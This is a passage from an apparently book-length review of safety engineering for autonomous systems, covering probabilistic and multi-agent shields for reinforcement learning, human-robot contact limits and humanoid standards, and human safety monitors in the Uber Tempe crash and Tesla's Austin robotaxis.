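where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action carries a risk of 1 per cent, the shield allows up to 2 per cent, and if the safest carries 20 per cent, it allows up to 40. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. There is always an action left, even for a robot facing the faster person in the corridor.

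This kind of shield needs probabilities. For the video game Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each one moved in each direction, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They then used these frequencies as a model of the ghosts in larger mazes. The shield looked ten steps ahead, partly because errors in a learned model build up over time. The results come from 300 training games per maze:

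| Maze and number of ghosts | Computing time on one processor core | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield helps less as the number of ghosts grows, because several ghosts can encircle Pac-Man and a ten-step lookahead detects this too late. It still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues also simulated a forklift sharing a warehouse with other forklifts. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings added little.

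The weakness of this approach is that small risks add up. The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely. Suppose a robot makes 100 road crossings, and the shield allows an extra 1 per cent risk of a collision at each one. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

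An ideal shield would keep every agent's total risk below a set limit and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove by construction that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which no shield can do both.

The argument uses a limit of 50 per cent. A coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, and each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one. An agent that would choose disaster in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50 per cent, which is within the limit. A second kind of agent, which would choose disaster in both rooms, has a risk of 100 per cent. The agent enters only one room in any single run, so the shield has no evidence of what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows disaster in both rooms therefore lets the second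 kind of agent exceed the limit, while a shield that blocks disaster in either room interferes with an agent that was within it.

Heck and colleagues' shield blocks more actions in order to keep risk within the limit. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run it reviews the actions it blocked, and permits one in future only if even the riskiest agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, an agent that ignored safety had a 24 per cent risk of a bad outcome. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent. The new shield reduced the risk to 16 per cent and allowed 54 per cent of the agent's choices. A classical shield removed the risk but allowed only 21 per cent of choices. The new shield could check at least 700 choices per second in every test.

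Somebody still has to choose the limit. Jansen and colleagues suggest 0.5 per cent as a sensible limit on the probability that an autonomous taxi collides with another car. If that limit applied to each trip, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day could have five collisions a day without exceeding it.

### Several agents at once

The number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map of 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 combinations of positions and five have ten billion.

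ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compare two shield designs. A *centralised* shield checks the joint action of all agents and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. *Factored* shields each monitor one block of the map. An agent can cross from one block to another only if the shields for both blocks allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

Both designs eliminated collisions between two robots on all four grid maps, but the researchers could not compute a centralised shield for more than two robots on those maps. In a separate test, four agents started on opposite sides of an open space and had to swap places. They collided 14,419 times over 20,000 training runs without shields and never with factored shields, although they earned more reward without shields. Every shield that the researchers did compute took less than two minutes.

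Factored shields can be too restrictive at the borders between blocks. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) point out that a shield has no information about the neighbouring block, so it may stop an agent from following another across the border even when the way is clear. Their shields merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart. Because the shields rely on a learned model and look only a fixed number of steps ahead, they provide safety only with high probability. If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a single centralised shield, which requires as much computation as any other centralised shield.

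*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives each agent its own shield, with no communication between agents. The main example is a line of cars in which each must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. At first, only the last car can have a shield that guarantees this, because the others can't prevent the car behind from hitting them, and after a crash they can no longer control their own gaps.

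The solution is to let the cars rely on one another in a fixed order. The rear car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the car in front. The next car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on up the line. Without a fixed order, two guarantees could each depend on the other, and the reasoning would be circular.

Computing separate shields takes far less time than computing a centralised one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

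They also trained cars without shields, subtracting reward for unsafe states. Many of these runs still ended in violations. The best unshielded policy scored better than the shielded one, but it did so by driving very close to the car in front, risking a crash.

Each guarantee holds only if the others it relies on hold. If a person took over one of the cars in the line, the car ahead could no longer assume that it was safe from being hit from behind. The model also limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, while real cars can brake several times harder. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' agents all obey their shields, but pedestrians do not. These methods are much better suited to a warehouse where one company controls every vehicle than to a pavement.

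### When people do not fit the model

The 2025 paper *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* argues that existing shields treat a fixed model of the environment as correct, and that when the model is wrong, a shield may block useful behaviour or keep the agent from ever finishing its task. It proposes stating the assumptions explicitly, checking them while the system runs, and repairing the specification when one fails.

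Detecting a false assumption helps in the next encounter but may happen too late to help in the current one. In the corridor, the first evidence that a person can move two cells at once may be the collision at d = 3.

Another approach is to allow for uncertainty from the start. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data to estimate a range for each probability instead of a single value, and requires the shield to be safe for every value in the range. If the true values lie inside the ranges, which the method ensures with high confidence, the agent is safe during training and afterwards. With more data, the ranges narrow and the shield can allow more actions.

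Modelling rare behaviour requires a lot of data. Suppose researchers record 1,000 steps by people near a robot and never see anyone move two cells at once. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that spends 100 steps near people has a 26 per cent chance of meeting such a move. A robust shield has to allow for these moves, or researchers have to collect more data before using it.

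More data can't help if the model cannot represent a behaviour, or if the behaviour changes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that updates its probabilities while the agent runs, but the method assumes that engineers know all possible states and transitions and that the environment stays the same. If a robot's novelty affects how people behave, as Cheon and Shin expected, a model learned in its first month on a street may be wrong a year later.

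Designers can also assume the worst about other agents' behaviour instead of estimating it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. A shield that assumes the worst about the adversary lets the agent concentrate on the task, whereas an unshielded agent keeps getting caught. The software generates the model automatically from the code of a simulated grid world, which removes much of the labour of building a shield, but no such code exists for a pavement. Assuming the worst also works only if safety is possible in the worst case, and it isn't in the corridor when the person is faster than the robot.

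### Limited lookahead and excessive caution

When a model has too many states to check in full, a shield can look a limited number of steps ahead from the current state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for Atari video games, using the game emulator as the model. The best available agents violated most of the 42 safety properties the researchers defined across 31 games, and the lookahead improved the agents' overall safety.

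Limited lookahead makes the computation feasible but weakens the guarantee. In the corridor with the faster person, a shield that looked five steps ahead would classify any gap of six cells or more as safe, even though the person could catch the robot from any such gap by continuing to chase it. Pac-Man's shield failed against several ghosts for much the same reason.

A shield can also be too cautious. In one test, set in a slippery corridor with a pit, a classical shield stopped an agent that pursued only its goal from falling in, but blocked 98 per cent of its choices. With the limit set at 20 per cent, Heck and colleagues' own shield allowed 94 per cent of the agent's choices, but the risk of falling in was 12.5 per cent. The proof that no shield is ideal means that better engineering can't remove this trade-off altogether.

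In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' factored shields, the default safe action is to stay put. This is reasonable on a grid where every other agent also obeys a shield, but on a pavement a sudden stop can itself be a hazard.

### Agents that lean on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found that agents could become "overly reliant" on a shield and do badly when it was suddenly switched off, and that phasing it out helped.

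*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested shielding in a game where two snakes compete for apples. After 270,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the agents did about equally well with the shield, but the agent that had trained without a shield did best when it was off. Even agents that had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training did worse. This may be because they lost points for actions that might lead to a collision later, while the agent trained without a shield learned from actual collisions.

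*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) replies that this dependence doesn't matter as long as the filter stays on in use. That is a good answer when the shield's model is right. But if a person does something the model rules out, the shield may let a dangerous action through, and an agent that has always relied on the shield is more likely to propose one. Developers can measure this effect in simulation by adding simulated people who break the model's assumptions and comparing agents trained with and without the shield.

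## Robot arms and humanoids working beside people

Every shield depends on what its designers assume about people. Engineers who put robot arms next to factory workers start by assuming that nobody approaches the robot faster than a fixed speed. Most industrial robots work behind fences that keep people away. Where there is no fence, engineers rely mainly on two protections. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how close people are, and the robot stops before anyone can reach it. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but only with a force and pressure below set limits.

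The international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished installation; both have new 2025 editions. The detailed rules for robots that share space with workers were published separately in 2016, as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition incorporates these rules and that ISO/TS 15066 will later become a standard of its own. The 2016 document is still on sale, and ISO (2025) describes the new Part 2 as complementing it. Part 2 does not cover places open to the public, such as a shop where customers can reach the arm.

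### How far away is far enough

The *protective separation distance* is the shortest distance the rules allow between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains the terms of the formula. For constant speeds it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

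| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r·T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, plus errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.20 m |
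| S | Required distance | 1.09 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the gap shrinks to 1.09 metres. More than half of that distance comes from the person's movement.

Slow sensors increase the distance required between a person and a robot. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time needed to detect a worker as a separate delay. Both keep moving during that time, so with the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.0 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres.

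| Extra sensing delay | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.35 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.39 m |
| 1 s | 3.69 m |

With a one-second delay, a robot in a busy workshop might hardly ever move.

Fast sensing and hard braking shorten the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 metres for the UR10e, an arm that can move at 5 metres per second, before allowing for a reaching hand or errors in the person's measured position. This looks optimistic because it assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds over 0.05 metres. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which raises the result to 0.436 metres.

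Engineers use a default walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when the sensors don't measure how fast people move. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.20 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the example needs to stop. The required distance would then be 1.65 metres, and a robot set to 1.09 metres would still be moving when the runner reached it.

### How hard a robot may press

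To limit contact forces, engineers need to know how much force each part of the body can take. ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit at the onset of pain, which researchers measure by causing volunteers slight pain.

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the force until it hurt. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary by the German accident insurers who funded the work, gives a median threshold of 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger. (One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams.) At the finger, the most sensitive tenth of people felt pain at 35 newtons or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none below 102. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises. DGUV considers the thresholds safe limits when a healthy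 person is clamped but warns against applying them to sick people.

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an earlier study, but for impacts and blunt contacts the committee had only estimates from the literature. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues set out to replace those estimates with measurements on 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, though no single test involved more than 41 people.

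A hand-cranked device imitated clamping by pushing a probe into the body at one millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch. A pendulum imitated impacts, striking a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might damage nerves. They also had the team start with arms and legs and move on to more vulnerable places only after confirming that pain came well before injury. No volunteer was injured.

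These are some of the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contacts:

| Place on the body | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forehead | 110 N | 150 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |
| Shin | 150 N | 260 N |

Each limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as in ISO/TS 15066, so three-quarters of people would already feel pain by the time the force reached the limit. For a blunt object clamping the forehead, the fitted curve has a median threshold of about 60 newtons, little more than half the proposed limit. Such limits are hard to reconcile with the rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain.

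Behrens and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that limits based on pain may be too strict. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the pain limits, so robots may be working more slowly than injury prevention requires.

The studies also disagree. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz clamping test on eleven people, the 90th-percentile pressure at the abdomen was 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 in Mainz. Across the body, the Mainz pressures were nearly three times as high on average. If the lower values are right, the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 allow contacts that hurt far more than the committee intended. Eleven people is a small group, but a separate study of 90 men came much closer to their results than to those from Mainz. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37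 people, also found that results varied considerably between studies and attributed this to differences in how each study made contact.

### Computing everywhere a person could reach

A fixed distance takes no account of where the robot's arm is going or which part of a person is close to it. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a shield that does. It protects people from an arm controlled by reinforcement learning. The agent chooses a new target five times a second, and the shield repeats these steps 250 times a second:

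1. Plan the next few milliseconds of the movement the agent wants, followed by braking to a full stop along the same path.
2. Compute all the space the arm could pass through before it stops.
3. Compute all the space that any part of the person's body could reach by then, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, carry out the next piece of the movement. If they do, brake along the last path that passed the check.

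The proof works like the one for the Auto GCAS switching condition, with a stopped arm as the safe state. The shield can't prevent someone from walking into a stopped arm, but Thumm and Althoff count such contact as safe.

The simulated test of the shield used a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, an agent without the shield hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes. The agents with and without the shield both reached the target about 65 per cent of the time, and the shielded agent failed mostly because the person was in the way.

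In a second test, the person stood on the arm's shortest route to the target. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded agent learned to go around the person. A moving arm never hit the person in either test while the shield was on.

The simulated person could not react to the arm, and in about 10 per cent of the shielded episodes with random targets, the person walked into the stationary arm. This is the replay problem again, but it matters less here because the proof covers any movement up to the assumed speed. The success rates are less certain, since a real worker might step back to let the arm pass or avoid it altogether.

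### What safety costs in speed

In a follow-up, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, measured how much each kind of protection slows a robot down. Six people did five jobs, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, within reach of an arm that was switched off. The researchers recorded their movements and then simulated the arm working among them. The table gives the share of its path that the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no protection:

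| Protection | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before a person could reach the arm | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

SARA shield is a new method that lets a robot arm touch people as long as the contact energy stays below a limit. Its main advantage comes from working out whether the arm could clamp someone against a table or another part of the robot, because a hand that is free to move away can take a much harder knock than a trapped one.

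When a tool with a narrow edge touches a hand, the energy limit is 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free. In one of the team's tests, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was 4.26 kg. The energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so the arm may move at up to 0.10 metres per second if the hand is trapped and 0.42 metres per second if it is free.

A simpler option in the ISO standard treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed the same arm carries 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for the trapped hand. Thumm and colleagues therefore argue that the standard's simple rules don't guarantee safety with heavy arms or sharp tools.

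A real arm using SARA shield completed 93.7 per cent of the path with a person working beside it, compared with 55.9 per cent using the shield that stops the arm before any contact. The researchers checked the forces by having the arm hit a measuring device and a pendulum instead of people. None of the 100 force measurements in the clamping tests exceeded its limit.

SARA shield's guarantee assumes that people don't move into a painful contact themselves. If an arm moving at 0.4 metres per second meets a hand coming the other way at 1.6, they collide at 2 metres per second. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the impact has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still.

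### When stopping makes the robot fall

All of these methods treat a stationary robot as safe. That works for an arm bolted to a table, because its brakes can hold it still when the power is off. A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Neither protection works when a robot falls. A robot 1.7 metres tall that falls over without bending can hit someone 1.7 metres away, beyond the 1.09 metres in the earlier example. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 530 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but Thumm and colleagues' limit for a blunt blow to the chest is 1.6 joules.

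Humanoids therefore need a backup controller that moves them into a stable position, for example by sitting or kneeling. The motors, battery and balance software have to keep working in an emergency, when engineers would normally want to cut the power. The manoeuvre also takes time. If the robot in the earlier example needed two seconds to sit down instead of 0.3 seconds to stop, the person could walk 3.36 metres in the meantime, and the required distance would be at least 3.81 metres.

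The rules for such machines are still being prepared. The proposal for the new standard, ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. By mid-2026, ISO was consulting its committee on a draft that covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

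In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 without waiting for the standard. This humanoid is designed to work near people without the barriers that earlier Digits required. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. This description comes from the company, and the article gives no test results for how often it fails to detect someone or falls while sitting down.

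Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had injured nobody in that time, the 3/n rule would show only that injuries happen less often than about once every 21,700 hours, or roughly eleven years of full-time work. Such a record would also be weak evidence about Digit 5's safety, because the earlier models worked behind barriers that kept people too far away to test how the robots reacted to them.

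There is little public evidence about injuries caused by humanoids. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) mentions a safety lawsuit in its profile of the founder of Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoids. A lawsuit alone does not establish that the company's robots are unsafe.

Figure AI is promising robots for homes, and Agility sees factory work as the path into homes. ISO 25785-1 would not cover a humanoid in a home, where it could fall on a child or a frail person. The Mainz study included neither group, since its volunteers were healthy adults aged 18 to 66.

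## People as safety monitors of test cars, from Tempe to the robotaxis

No barrier keeps strangers away from a self-driving car being tested on a public road, so developers have relied on a safety driver, who acts as both runtime monitor and backup controller, like the pilots in the X-62A. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

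The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's sensor logs, its camera footage and the driver's phone records.

### The last six seconds

The car was a modified Volvo XC90, driving itself at 44 miles an hour on a dry, lit road with a speed limit of 45. Its sensors, which included radar and a laser scanner called lidar, first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away.

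| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
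| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

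### The brakes that did not act

With 1.2 seconds left, only hard braking could help. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared per second. When avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began.

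After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the whole remaining distance would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to about 18, if the brakes had reached that rate at once. But Uber's second limit let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds.

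Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar trade-off, but their system backed up a pilot who was already flying the aircraft, while Uber relied on a person who had nothing to do until something went wrong.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two companies thought their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

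Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

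### The driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after the car hit Herzberg.

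The board concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The board found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, such as the inability to predict Herzberg's path. The board expected a system under development to make errors, so the number of other protections mattered. Uber had removed one by disabling the Volvo's automatic braking without matching all of its abilities.

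About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to simplify the recording, so that it could run more cars. The board found that this removed a second pair of eyes and gave the driver more to do.

Uber could have discovered that drivers were using their phones, because every car had a camera pointing at the driver. The camera served as an offline monitor, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings. Their occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for good performance in late 2017. The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack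 of measures against inattention as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The crash was hard to predict from the cars' record. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, the true rate could still have been as high as one death in about 17,000 trips under the 3/n rule.

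### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The board attributed the driver's long distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. The board cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

People's attention also declines when they have nothing else to do. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each later half hour.

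In a 1993 study that the board cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people monitor automation. In a flight simulation, 24 volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they also had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting the system's failures. This difference disappeared when 16 other people had only the automatic system to watch.

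These experiments suggest that a safety driver should have few other duties and short shifts. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. But no laboratory session reproduces the months of uneventful driving that may precede the first serious failure on the road. The driver in Tempe had completed the same test route 73 times before the crash.

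### Tesla's monitors and their removal

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). TechSpot reports that the company put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat. Electrek says each monitor kept a finger on a kill switch to stop the car.

A person in that seat can stop the car but cannot easily steer it around a hazard or get it moving again. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped in a street and failed to move off, and the monitor had to ask Tesla's remote staff for help, according to a Samaa TV report based on Tesla's crash filings.

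Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Months later, in August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026) explains that the evidence came from a website that tracks the cars.

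In September, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs into service in Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or brake pedal (ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026)), so nobody on board could take over the driving. Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have these controls, with a person supervising. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists four crashes for each type of car. The supervised cars crashed in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa.

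### What the crash reports show

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By Motorhead's count, Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

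To turn such counts into rates, analysts need the number of miles driven. Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 800,000 miles for the first 14 crashes, when a monitor was on board for nearly all the driving. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly two million miles through September.

| | With monitors, to early 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
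| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 83,000 |

The apparent improvement in the cars' safety after the monitors left could easily be chance, because the numbers are so small. Tesla may also have improved the software in the meantime, or removed monitors first where the driving was easiest. To measure what the monitors contributed, Tesla would have to publish how often they intervened and what would have happened otherwise. Electrek notes that no data exist on how many crashes the monitors prevented.

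The choice of human benchmark makes an even bigger difference. Electrek and Fortune compare the monitored cars with three different estimates for human drivers:

| Human benchmark | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Robotaxi rate compared with human rate |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4 times |
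| One crash per 200,000 miles, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 4 | 3.5 times |

None of these comparisons is fair. Robotaxi reports include events that a human driver would rarely mention to the police. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger who reported seeking medical care. Loynds lists a Cybercab that touched an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour and another that someone hit from behind while it was stopped or moving slowly in traffic. The human figures are also national averages, while the robotaxis drove in particular cities. In Fortune (2026), the transport researcher David Zipper warns that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, even though Waymo's cars have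 driven far more miles.

For months, outsiders couldn't tell Tesla's serious crashes from its minor ones. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that the company withheld every description as confidential business information and added an injury and a hospital visit to one July 2025 report only five months later. Tesla's descriptions later became public, but sources still disagree about the Cybercab injury crashes. Loynds reports a hospital visit after a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour, whereas Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes both Cybercab injury crashes to high-speed trials with test drivers.

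The descriptions also revealed that in five crashes a remote operator had taken over from the software and was steering the car. Motorhead found that Tesla still recorded its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of them did not list a remote operator in the field for the driver. Loynds points out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports can't be used to measure how risky takeovers are, because a takeover that goes well never produces a crash report.

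Crash reports also omit hazards that cause no harm. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars repeatedly endangered children without adding to the crash count. NHTSA estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. Because the fleet has grown so much from the original dozen, the rise from three crashes a month to nine could reflect more driving, worse driving or both.

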